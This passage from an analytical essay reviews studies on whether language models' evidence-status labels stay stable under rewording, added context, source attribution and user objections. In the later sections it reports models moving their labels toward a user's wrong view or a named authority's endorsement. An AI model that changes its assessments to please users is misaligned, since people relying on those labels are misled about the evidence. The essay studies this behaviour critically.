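| Use the probability of the answer's words | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
| Read the model's internal state after the answer | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
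| Read the model's internal state after the question | 0.98 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Across all ten methods on these two collections, robustness and stability were at least 0.89, and sensitivity was at most 0.25. The method in the bottom row can't respond to the answer because it takes its measurement before the model answers. Xia and colleagues suspect that methods that use information from closer to the answer are more sensitive, but they did not test this separately. Larger models did only slightly better.

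Stated confidence, in the top row, is the nearest of these to a status label, and it was among the steadiest and least sensitive. But on PopQA it differed from the models' actual accuracy by about 61 percentage points, so its steadiness under rewording is weak evidence that it is reliable. The sensitivity score would need adapting for status labels, because two claims with different meanings can both deserve "established".

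### Rewording the request

The instructions in that experiment varied in phrases like "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Rewording the request for confidence has larger effects. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took 99 trivia questions, kept each model's original answer fixed and asked again how likely that answer was to be right. They used a plain paraphrase of the request and a version that asked for the probability that the answer was *wrong*, which they subtracted from one.

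| Model | New request | Average shift | Crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed | 0.043 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed | 0.066 | 6.1% |

Each of these percentages represents four to nine of the 99 answers. Meyer and colleagues don't report repeating an identical request, so some of the shifts may be variation that would occur without rewording. This applies mainly to Claude Sonnet 5, because they couldn't set its temperature. DeepSeek Flash ran at temperature zero, so its shifts are harder to attribute to chance. Rewording didn't consistently help or hurt the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The paraphrase improved DeepSeek's ability, while both new wordings reduced Claude's.

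An average shift of 0.05 or so sounds harmless, and for a number it mostly is. A label with sharp boundaries treats it differently. A move from 0.79 to 0.81 changes the word that the reader sees, while a move from 0.82 to 0.99 changes nothing. If a model's labels came from an underlying score with boundaries at $t_1, t_2, \dots$, and rewording shifted that score by small amounts $\delta$ unrelated to the score, the flip rate would be roughly

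$$\text{flip rate} \approx \mathbb{E}|\delta| \times \sum_k g(t_k)$$

where $\mathbb{E}|\delta|$ is the average size of the shift and $g(t_k)$ is how densely the scores are packed around boundary $k$. If the scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density is 1 everywhere, and an average shift of 0.084 flips about 8% of labels at each boundary. A scale of three labels has two boundaries and would lose about 17%. The four-level climate scale would lose about 25%. A finer scale therefore flips more often even when the model is no less steady, and two experiments with different numbers of labels can't simply compare flip rates. Real scores also bunch together, so much depends on whether a boundary runs through the bunch.

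It isn't clear, though, that models produce labels by rounding a score. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their certainty in three formats. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five phrases from "certain" to "no idea", and decided whether to bet on an answer, with one point gained if it was right, two lost if it was wrong and zero for a pass. If all three formats reflected the same underlying certainty, they should have ranked the answers in much the same order. The researchers had set a rank correlation of 0.60 in advance as the minimum for agreement, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the phrases, 0.25 between the phrases and the bet, and −0.07 between the number and the bet.

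Part of the explanation is that the models' stated percentages varied little, as 13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or higher. But that can't be the full explanation, because the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90. Under those rules, answering beats passing on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. These formats differ far more than two paraphrases do, and the figures may not carry over to leading systems because the models have at most 7 billion parameters. Still, the figures are evidence against assuming that a model's percentage can stand in for the label it would have chosen, and applying confidence studies to status labels depends on that assumption.

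### Unrelated text around the claim

A claim can keep its exact wording while the text around it changes, for instance when a user pastes it in after a long document. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such changes with a method called P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth). They had 21 open models judge true statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. The models could answer "true", "false" or "neither", but were not asked for status labels such as "established" or "speculative".

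The models then judged the same statements with 100 others placed in front and presented as true. Some of the added statements came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used made-up names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The added statements are irrelevant to whether Surat is in India. A retraction is a case where a model first called a true statement true, then chose "false" or "neither" after the other statements were added.

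In the median model, the made-up names caused retractions of 51% to 53% of the statements about cities and 49% to 67% of those about words, depending on how the researchers generated the names. Fictional statements caused retractions of 27% and 34%, respectively. When the researchers used only fictional statements that are true within their own stories, the figures were 17% and 29%.

Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Models have probably read about Bikini Bottom many times, but never about Norminsk. Most training data isn't public, so the researchers inferred familiarity from where the statements came from and checked that the made-up names were less predictable to the models. Some retractions may be reasonable, because a page of unknown place names could suggest that the conversation is about an invented world, where "neither" is a sensible answer. The retraction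 rate counts "neither" the same as "false".

Half is still a lot, and the statements that models retracted were not a random sample. An exploratory analysis, in which Claude Sonnet 4 proposed themes, found that 15 models retracted statements involving rare or obscure concepts and 12 retracted statements with technical terminology. Ten models retracted medical claims that depend on a qualifier, such as the type of disease. Research summaries are full of such material, so their labels may be less stable than tests on capital cities suggest.

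A later study asks how well a belief holds up beside the *other* things a model accepts. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The Oslo belief is more fragile, although the two probabilities are equal. Their measure for a believed statement $P$ is

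$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P\mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

where $x$ runs over all the other statements that the model does not reject, and $t$ is the lowest probability at which it still counts as believing something. They estimated the probabilities by training a classifier on the internal activity of 12 open models as each processed sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$." No model retracted anything in this part of the study. The typical model's average score was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words, so a belief about a city stayed above the threshold beside 88% of the other statements.

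A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in these scores. To test whether the rest of the variation affected behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs with similar probabilities and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The model's support moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The confidence interval lay wholly above zero in only 11 combinations, so the evidence for any single one is weak. A low score isn't always a fault, because a model should become less sure that Oslo is in Norway if it accepts that Oslo is in Sweden.

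### A claim inside somebody's belief

People usually introduce a claim with a phrase like "I'm certain that" or "I vaguely remember that," which tells the model about the speaker but doesn't change the evidence for the claim. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested 18 such phrases on ten open models, using 500 true and 500 false claims. The prompt had the form "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" The right answer is always yes, even when X is false, because the question is about the speaker.

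Models often answered no when the claim was false, and how often they did so depended on the opening phrase. With "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 percentage points lower on false claims than on true ones. The gap was 49 points for "I am certain" and 28 for "I believe". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was instead 14 points higher on false claims. The five largest models performed well when the speaker claimed to be 0% to 80% confident, but at 100% their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points.

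In 42.9% of a sample of written-out reasoning, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true instead of answering the question it was asked. On false claims, those responses were right only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for openings such as "I believe" and "I am certain".

Nguyen and Salim did not ask how well established X was, so the size of these gaps doesn't measure flips in status labels. The confusion they found could still plausibly affect those labels. A status label should describe the evidence for a claim, and a model that instead judges whether the claim is true would label a true claim with thin support "established". The opening phrase might then determine whether the model judges the evidence or the truth of the claim.

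### When a rewording changes the claim

Many rewordings change the claim, in which case a new label may be correct. Careless paraphrasing could therefore explain a good part of any flip rate. The usual check is whether the original and reworded sentences each imply the other. "Stockings reduce swelling" implies "stockings may reduce swelling", but the second doesn't imply the first, so they are different claims. The difference usually comes from a few small words. Replacing "reduces" with "is linked to" turns a causal claim into a correlation, and leaving out "in mice" makes a finding about mice read as one about people.

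In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to restate 191,817 claims from two fact-checking collections in five framings each, without changing what the claims asserted. Another model of the same size then judged whether each restatement still answered the same yes-or-no question as the original.

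| Framing | What the restatement adds | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Credit to an unnamed expert or institution | 97.2% |
| Sensationalist | Dramatic language | 96.1% |
| Emotional | Emotional language | 94.4% |
| Prestige | An association with status or elite institutions | 91.3% |
| Consensus | A statement that most people agree | 80.8% |

The check was lenient, since its instructions allowed extra information that supported the framing, and a small model can miss things. In one example from De Lima and colleagues, the original claim is that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas. The emotional version reads "Texas is the birthplace of the legendary blues guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan." This version omits Dallas, so it would also be true if Vaughan had been born in Houston.

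The consensus framing is less suitable for testing status labels than its pass rate suggests. "It is widely acknowledged that Vaughan was born in Dallas" may answer the same question about Vaughan, but it also asserts that people agree, and agreement is part of what a status label describes. If "it is widely acknowledged that" is added to a statement of one theory of high-temperature superconductivity, the resulting sentence is false even if the theory turns out to be right. A test of rewording should leave out such restatements. Rewordings that credit the claim to an unnamed expert are attributions and need a separate test.

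Framing did seem to affect judgments of truth. De Lima and colleagues trained a Llama model on ordinary fact-checking examples, then gave it false claims. On average, it assigned the original wordings a 0.53 probability of being true, compared with 0.62 for the consensus versions and 0.43 for the sensationalist ones. A similarly trained Mistral model assigned 0.61 to the original wordings, 0.71 to the consensus versions and 0.73 to the sensationalist ones. These shifts come from models that were barely better than chance at the task. In a separate study with 120 people, framing changed how often they accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones.

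The pass rates also limit how many flips the sceptic can attribute to changes in the claim. Suppose 15% of labels flip after an unfiltered set of restatements. If 19.2% of the restatements changed the claim, as in the consensus set, all of those flips could be legitimate. If only 2.8% did, as in the authoritative set, at least 12.2 of the 15 percentage points must come from restatements that kept the meaning, assuming the checker was right. Researchers who publish a flip rate for rewordings should therefore also publish the share of paraphrases that changed the claim, separately for each kind of paraphrase.

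The evidence on compression stockings supplies a pair in which the label ought to change:

- "Compression stockings may reduce swelling on long flights."
- "Compression stockings reduce swelling on long flights."

Read literally, the sentence with "may" means only that a reduction is possible. The large difference in the studies supports that, so "established" is a fair label. Without "may", the sentence states that the effect occurs. The GRADE rating for that effect is low, so the label should move towards "speculative". If a model gave both sentences the same label, its labelling would look stable but would not reflect this difference. However, many people read "may" as a comment on the evidence rather than as part of the claim. On that reading, both sentences make the same claim and should get the low label. The request therefore has to specify whether the model should label the sentence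 as written or the claim without its hedges.

In another pair, nothing relevant changes:

- "Compression stockings lower the risk of symptomless deep vein thrombosis on flights of more than six hours."
- "On flights lasting over six hours, wearing compression stockings makes a symptomless clot in a deep vein less likely."

Both sentences describe the same travellers, length of flight, kind of clot and direction of effect, and both give the stockings as the cause. Each sentence implies the other, and the GRADE rating for both is high. If a model labels one "established" and the other "contested" more often than variation between repeated runs would explain, the wording is causing the difference.

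## Does the label depend on who is said to have made the claim?

Changing a claim's attribution is easier to test than rewording it in one respect: the claim itself stays the same, so nobody has to check that two versions mean the same thing. But the result is harder to judge, because a reader can sometimes infer something about the evidence from a name.

Researchers have attributed identical text to people from different countries, to journals, to professions and to universities, and recorded how models responded. They measured agreement, factual errors, multiple-choice answers, review scores or credibility, but did not ask the models for a status label, so the results are only indirect evidence about labels.

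### The same statement from different countries

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, renewable energy and Taiwan's sovereignty, giving "the right position to hold". All four models then rated their agreement with all 4,800 statements on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated each statement once with no author and nine times with an author added, such as "a person", "a person from China" or a named language model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

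When the prompt named no source, average agreement was generally above 90%. The table shows how much it changed, in percentage points, when the prompt named one. The last column covers only three topics: Taiwan's sovereignty and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

| Model | "An LLM", all topics | "A person from China", three political topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −0.53 | −24.43 |
| Grok 2 | −0.34 | −14.22 |
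| Mistral Large | −0.85 | −4.51 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | +0.60 | −2.64 |

Whether the text was credited to a person or a language model hardly mattered. Crediting it to "a person" raised o3-mini's agreement by 0.67 points, almost exactly as much as crediting it to a language model did. The stated author's nationality had a much larger effect. Even over the full set of topics, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.18 points when the text was credited to a Chinese author.

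Naming a nationality did not always lower agreement. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements credited to a Chinese person and slightly less with those credited to an American. On the environment, Germani and Spitale saw no visible effect of Chinese authorship. In one example, Grok 2 scored its agreement with a statement in favour of publicly funded universal health care at 0.95 when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from "a person from the USA". Its stated reason was that the position didn't match the American system. DeepSeek Reasoner scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 0.85 from "a person" and 0 from "a person from China", with the explanation that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view.

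Germani and Spitale infer that the models were judging whether the statement suited its supposed author. If so, the models were answering "would such a person think this?" instead of "is this right?" Models did the reverse in Nguyen and Salim's experiment, checking the fact when asked about a speaker's belief. Each model in Germani and Spitale's study rated each version of a statement only once, so part of the drop in any single example could be variation between repeated ratings. But chance is unlikely to explain an average drop of 24 points over hundreds of statements.

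These statements were mostly opinions about policy. A person's nationality can predict their opinion on Taiwan, but it is a much weaker guide to whether compression stockings prevent clots, so I expect a smaller effect on the label of a medical claim. The average shifts for "an LLM" were tiny, but even an average of half a point can hide larger shifts in opposite directions on individual statements, and whether a label flips depends on the shift for its own statement.

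### Journals, citations and job titles

Research summaries usually attribute a claim by citing a paper. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) attached citations to 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, about half of them true. Each citation gave an author, a year and a venue, usually a journal. Some citations referred to real publications and others were invented, with venues from a pool of 480 in four tiers of prestige. The researchers used forty templates to vary the format, for instance by putting the citation before the claim, inside it or in a footnote.

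The experiment tested seven models, four of them on a sample of 15,000 prompts. Another model, Qwen3-8B, was told which claims were true and checked each reply for a "hallucination", so the experiment measured how often replies contained factual errors.

The prestige of the source had no consistent effect on the label. Error rates differed between the four prestige tiers by 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model, and didn't rise or fall steadily from the bottom tier to the top in any model. Error rates varied by less than 2 points between surnames from different parts of the world in the three models tested on the full set. Citation format mattered more, with gaps of 4 to 17 points between formats. Opening with "According to" and the source had the highest or second-highest error rate of any format in five of the seven models.

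Adding an invented citation to a true claim also raised errors, by 22.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 19.6 in GPT 5.4 mini, 15.0 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.2 in Gemma 4 31B, and 3 to 4 in the other three models. Real citations raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models.

Invented citations reduced errors on false claims by between 6.5 and 13.9 points in Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT 5.4 mini, but increased these models' errors on true claims. If an error on a true claim usually means denying it, and an error on a false claim usually means accepting it, then these three models accepted fewer claims of either kind when a citation was present, which explains both results. That explanation doesn't work for the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, which made more errors on both true and false claims.

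Some of this suspicion may have been justified. Many of the citations were fake, and the "real" ones attached to general-knowledge claims came from unrelated papers, because those claims were taken from Wikipedia and had no academic source. Invented citations also did the most harm on general-knowledge claims, where Llama got 77.9% of the true claims wrong and Claude Haiku 77.4%. A model that replies "I can't find this paper" is right about the citation, but a judge limited to yes or no might still count the reply as denying the claim. Khurana and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 from a human check of 1,500 replies, but that doesn't show how such replies should be counted. A model asked for status labels could make a similar mistake by calling a well-supported claim "contested" because the reference beside it looks odd.

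Rank had a much stronger effect in an experiment that stated it explicitly. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Below each question they added one line saying that a person of a given rank "thinks the answer is" a particular option, with no reason. They used four ranks in each field, and a person of each rank endorsed the right answer in one prompt and a wrong answer in another. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a small DeepSeek-R1 model on medical exam questions. Without the added line, the model got 54.3% of these questions right.

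| Who endorsed the answer | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

This model's accuracy rose from 54% to 92% when a physician gave it the right answer and fell to 19% when the physician was wrong. The model also became more confident when the physician misled it, in that it concentrated its probability on fewer options.

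Oddly, the top row shows that the model became less accurate when a first-year student endorsed the right answer, and its accuracy fell more than when the student endorsed a wrong one. At least four other models also scored better on these questions when the student was wrong than when the student was right, as if a beginner's endorsement counted against an option.

The comparison with the no-endorsement version is hard to interpret. Qwen-2.5-14B gained 18 points when a first-year student endorsed a *wrong* answer, so the extra line may have helped for reasons unrelated to its content, perhaps by clarifying the expected form of answer. Comparisons between ranks avoid this problem because every version contains the extra line, and they still show a steep rise from student to physician.

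The two experiments presented authority differently, so their results can differ without either being wrong. To respond to a journal's prestige, a model has to recognise the name and recall the journal's standing, whereas "board-certified physician" states the credential directly. The mention of a physician also singled out one option among several, while the citation accompanied a claim that the model could only accept or reject.

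### Three audits of AI reviewers

A similar contrast may explain why studies of models that review scientific manuscripts conflict. Reviewing a manuscript is closer to assigning a status label than answering a trivia question is, because the model can read the full text of the research. But the model still scores the quality of a paper rather than the strength of the evidence for a claim.

*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. The researchers removed everything that could identify the authors from 100 submissions to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 then scored each paper from 0 to 10. In some runs, a sentence in the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before the text, described the paper as coming from a "world-leading lab" or a "lesser-known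 institution". On average, the first description raised scores by 0.25 points and the second lowered them by 0.72. Scores fell for 88% of the papers under the second description.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of author identity on the scores that two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, gave 165 submissions to the following year's conference. Each model reviewed three versions of every paper three times: one without authors, one with authors from highly ranked institutions, and one with authors from invented institutions with modest names. Qwen's average scores were 7.43 without authors, 7.44 with prestigious ones and 7.38 with obscure ones. Pixtral's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08.

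*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the audit with the most repetitions, based on responses collected by February 2025. GPT-4o-mini acted as editor and reviewer for ten articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which the researchers credited to 40 invented names at four real universities. Harvard and Stanford represented high prestige, and two less prominent public universities in the same states represented low prestige. Low prestige reduced the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by about 0.6%. The reviewer also recommended rejection slightly more often for the low-prestige universities (7.2% against 6.7%), but that difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

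One audit found a clear penalty, another a slight penalty, and the third none. The results look different when they are put on the same ten-point scale and high prestige is compared directly with low.

| Reviewing model | How the prompt conveyed prestige | High-prestige score minus low-prestige score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | A sentence describing the lab's standing | 1.06 |
| GPT 5.1 | A sentence describing the lab's standing | 0.88 |
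| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Names of institutions, the obscure ones invented | 0.06 |
| Pixtral-Large | Names of institutions, the obscure ones invented | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Names of four real universities | 0.1 or less |

Alharbi's "no effect" and Howell and colleagues' "slight penalty" are about the same size. In relative terms, Alharbi's low-prestige scores are 0.8% and 0.7% below the high-prestige ones, and both differences fall between Howell and colleagues' two figures. Howell and colleagues had 80,000 responses to each prompt with a named author, enough to distinguish a difference of that size from zero. Alharbi's differences may still be due to chance, but they give no reason to think the two audits disagree.

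Another reason Alharbi's result doesn't prove fairness is that both models' scores barely varied with the quality of the paper. Without figures or author names, both gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to the clear rejections, the borderline papers and the clear acceptances, while human reviewers' averages for those groups ran from 3.4 to 6.8. A model that responds so little to quality may not respond to authorship either, just as a confidence estimator can stay steady by ignoring the answer. Alharbi's averages also can't rule out preferences that the final ratings hide. Howell and colleagues cite an audit of nine models in which preferences that looked weak in the final ratings reappeared in the probabilities behind them.

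The most obvious explanation for the gap of about one point in Wang and colleagues' results is how the cue was given. "Lesser-known institution" is already a judgement, and it appeared among the instructions, where a model might treat it as something it was supposed to use. An affiliation on a manuscript leaves the model to work out the institution's standing. This would also fit the difference between journal names and job titles. But the models differ too, and newer or more capable ones may respond more to any cue. Alharbi's models had also never encountered the invented institutions, so they may not have associated them with low standing. Separating these explanations would require giving one model the same papers with "Harvard University" in one run and "a world-leading university" in another.

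Howell and colleagues also found that naming any author lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with an anonymous paper, more than three times the difference between the two levels of prestige. A test that compares a Harvard paper only with an anonymous one would therefore mix the effect of Harvard with the effect of naming any author. Removing the names also doesn't always hide them from the model. GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of the ten articles before the researchers altered the titles and abstracts.

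### A spiritual leader and a scientist

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested whether a source's authority depends on the topic, whereas the studies so far treat it only as higher or lower. An earlier study had asked 10,195 people in 24 countries to rate the credibility of obscure statements that sound profound, such as a call to "explore the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". Some read that the statement came from a scientist, others that it came from a spiritual leader. Guan gave the same task to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which answered both as themselves and in the role of 301 of the original participants.

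On a seven-point scale, those participants rated the scientist's statements at 4.34 and the spiritual leader's at 3.69. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of the twelve combinations of model and format, and rated the two about equally in the others. Guan then wrote two equally meaningless statements in the vocabulary of physics. The spiritual leader's rating fell in all twelve combinations, and the scientist now led in ten. The test used only two statements of each kind, so it shows that the reversal can happen but not how common it is.

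The models seem to have given higher scores when the vocabulary matched the speaker. DeepSeek Reasoner did something similar when it gave a zero to a Chinese supporter of Taiwan's independence. A labelling model that worked this way would lower the label when the source was unexpected, for example when an economist made a claim about vaccines, even if the claim was standard. It would have no general bias towards scientists or Americans, so an audit for such a bias would miss the problem.

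### When authorship is evidence

A defender of the models could reply that they are right to care who is speaking. Physicians know more medicine than first-year students, and a reader with nothing else to go on should give their word more weight. For the question of whether a claim is *true*, this is correct, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(H\mid A)}{P(\neg H\mid A)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(A\mid H)}{P(A\mid \neg H)}$$

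An author's assertion should change a reader's confidence more on an open question than on a nearly settled one. Suppose the author is four times as likely to assert a claim if it is true as if it is false. A reader who began at 50% confidence should move to 80%, a gain of 30 points. A reader who already had strong evidence and began at 95% should move only to 98.7%, a gain of less than 4 points.

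By this standard, much of the deference to physicians was sensible. The small DeepSeek model answered correctly about half the time on its own, and outside the experiment a physician would usually be right. Mammen and colleagues made sources of every rank wrong as often as they were right, but a model that sees one prompt at a time has no way to detect this. The models were especially easy to sway on the mathematics questions, even though the prompt contained everything needed to solve them. But they had to choose an option without writing out any working, and their unaided accuracy was only 18% to 36%, so they couldn't make use of that information.

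Guan tested the effect of track records directly. In an invented village, one forecaster had predicted the river level correctly in 18 weeks out of 20, and another in 10 out of 20. Each then endorsed explanations of other events, such as that a fever came from conditions in the goat pens. The prompt contained the full record but no evidence about the fever. Models estimated the probability that each claim was true, and the difference between their estimates for claims endorsed by the two forecasters measures how much the record affected them.

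For new river forecasts, the gap was 15.5 to 41.1 percentage points. For hidden natural causes, it was 18.2 to 30.3 points in five models but only 3.3 points in Llama-3.3-70B. For spirits as the cause, it was at most 5.8 points. This may have been because the models gave spirits almost no chance to begin with, so Guan also had them answer as villagers who believed in spirits. The gap then stayed below 10 points in five models but rose to 18.4 points in Qwen3.5-27B.

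Five models also rated established scientific claims about the real world. The ratings started at 82 to 89 out of 100, and the forecaster's record shifted them by −4.5 to 10.8 points. Under Bayes' rule, the rating of a claim that already has strong support should shift little. But the record may have had little effect because skill at predicting rivers has little to do with most of science.

A status label describes the published evidence, not the probability that the claim is true, so the author bears on it less directly. If $L$ is a label and $E$ is a possible state of the evidence, then

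$$P(L\mid A) = \sum_{E} P(L\mid E)\,P(E\mid A)$$

The named author affects the label only through $P(E\mid A)$, the probability of the evidence given the author. A model that has never come across the studies of compression stockings could reasonably guess that a professor of vascular medicine is relying on trials and that an anonymous commenter may not be, and choose its label accordingly. Once the nine studies are in the prompt, the model no longer has to guess what the evidence is, so the sum reduces to $P(L\mid E)$, whoever is named.

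There are exceptions. "According to the IPCC" attributes a claim to a body that has reviewed the literature, so it comes close to reporting a reference label. Who ran the studies can also matter, because a company may have left unfavorable trials unpublished, and publication bias is one of the reasons for lowering a rating under GRADE. Who ran the studies is a fact about the evidence, so it doesn't change when a professor repeats the company's claim.

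Howell and colleagues make a stronger version of this argument for manuscripts. They accept that an affiliation can carry information about resources and track record, but argue that it carried none about the work under review, because the text was identical in every condition. They conclude that the penalty was bias. I think this conclusion is hasty, because the model had no information that the universities had been assigned at random. A reviewer can't tell from a manuscript whether the experiments were done carefully, and might think a well-funded laboratory more likely to have taken care. This defence may excuse a small difference in a score for overall quality, but it is much weaker for a label that is supposed to summarise what the studies report.

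How we should read each experiment therefore depends on what it gave the model. The three manuscript audits gave it the research itself. Germani and Spitale, Khurana and colleagues, and Guan's test of obscure statements gave it a claim and a source, so it had to infer the rest from a nationality, a citation or a role. Mammen and colleagues gave it a question and a job title. The largest shifts came from experiments that gave the model no evidence, as we would expect if models use names to fill gaps in what they know. But those experiments also used different models, cues and scales, and the one-point gap between labs appeared even though the prompt included the whole paper.

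None of these studies varied the source and the evidence together. A test of status labels could easily do so by asking for a label on the claim about stockings, crediting the claim to a professor, a manufacturer or nobody, and including a summary of the nine studies in half of the prompts. If the professor's name raises the label only when the summary is missing, the model may be using the name to guess what the studies found. If the name raises the label even when the summary is included, such guessing no longer explains the effect.

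## What happens to the label when a user disputes it?

The climate experiment by Koneru and colleagues is the closest direct test of how a user's objection affects a status label. It used 19 open models with 0.27 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training.

Each model labelled the 770 claims from the US climate assessment under 16 conditions, which combined four amounts of evidence with four kinds of user. The prompt contained one of the following:

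- the claim alone
- the claim and the assessment's description of the evidence, about 2,200 characters long on average
- both of these and the assessment's account of uncertainties and research gaps
- all of this and the authors' explanation of their confidence level

One user expressed no view. Another claimed to know the field and called the evidence weak. A third said the rating seemed too high and asked whether the model was overestimating. The last said several researchers had told him the evidence was limited.

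The three users with a view always asked for a wrong label, the one farthest from the reference label. They asked for "low" when the reference label was "high" or "very high", and for "very high" when it was "medium" or "low". Of the 770 claims, 587 had a reference label of "high" or "very high", so the results are mostly about users who doubt well-supported claims and much less about users who oversell weak ones.

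### How far the labels moved

When given only the claim, Mistral-7B matched the assessment on 52.9% of claims (about 407). When the user cited researchers who doubted the claim, it matched on 4.3% (about 33). Qwen2.5-7B's match rate fell from 50.5% to 7.4%.

Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-0.5B matched the assessment on none of the claims. If they had simply become more doubtful about everything, they would have answered "low" throughout and matched on the 13 claims that the assessment rates "low". Instead, they seem to have followed the user in both directions, lowering their ratings of strong claims and raising their ratings of weak ones.

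By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B matched on 31.8% of claims without pressure and 28.3% when the user cited researchers, but only 14.7% when the user questioned the rating. Llama would have looked like one of the steadier models if the experiment had used only the appeal to authority.

These percentages measure agreement with the experts, so they give only a minimum for the flip rate. At least 48.6% of Mistral's labels changed under the appeal to authority. For Llama the minimum is 3.5%, but the actual rate could be far higher, because Llama already disagreed with the assessment on 68.2% of claims and a change from one wrong label to another doesn't affect the score.

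Larger models did not consistently do better. Given only the claim and the same appeal to authority, Phi-4, with about 15 billion parameters, matched the experts' labels on 44.3% of claims, and Qwen2.5-32B matched them on 36%. The models also did not necessarily show more uncertainty when their labels changed. Mistral's ordinal variance stayed between 0.521 and 0.561 across conditions, even though its agreement with the experts fell sharply.

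### When more evidence made things worse

The next table shows the percentage of claims on which four models matched the assessment while the user cited doubting researchers.

| Model | Claim alone | With evidence | With research gaps too | With the authors' explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 47.3 |
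| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |

Describing the evidence restored much of Mistral's and Qwen's agreement with the experts. It lowered Gemma's and Llama's agreement, and adding the research gaps lowered it further.

Koneru and colleagues suggest that a model has more room to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour when it is given a list of uncertainties without the experts' verdict on them. If a user has just said that the evidence is limited, a page about missing data and open questions looks like confirmation. But the assessment describes gaps for every key message, including those it rates "very high", so the existence of gaps is little help in choosing the right label. The experts' explanation shows how much those gaps matter.

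This is a plausible account of part of the effect. Gemma lost 10.3 points when the description of the evidence was added and only another 4.9 when the gaps were added, while Llama lost 4.3 and then 4.6. Something other than the gaps must therefore have contributed, possibly the length of the prompt or the change in the question that came with the added evidence. No condition included the gaps without the description of the evidence, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the gaps.

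The recovery in the last column may also come from the models reading the answer in the prompt rather than reasoning better, since the authors' explanation normally states the confidence level in the assessment's standard terms. Even so, Gemma missed the reference label on more than half of the claims, and Qwen2.5-32B matched it on only 66.5%.

### Obedience or a changed judgement

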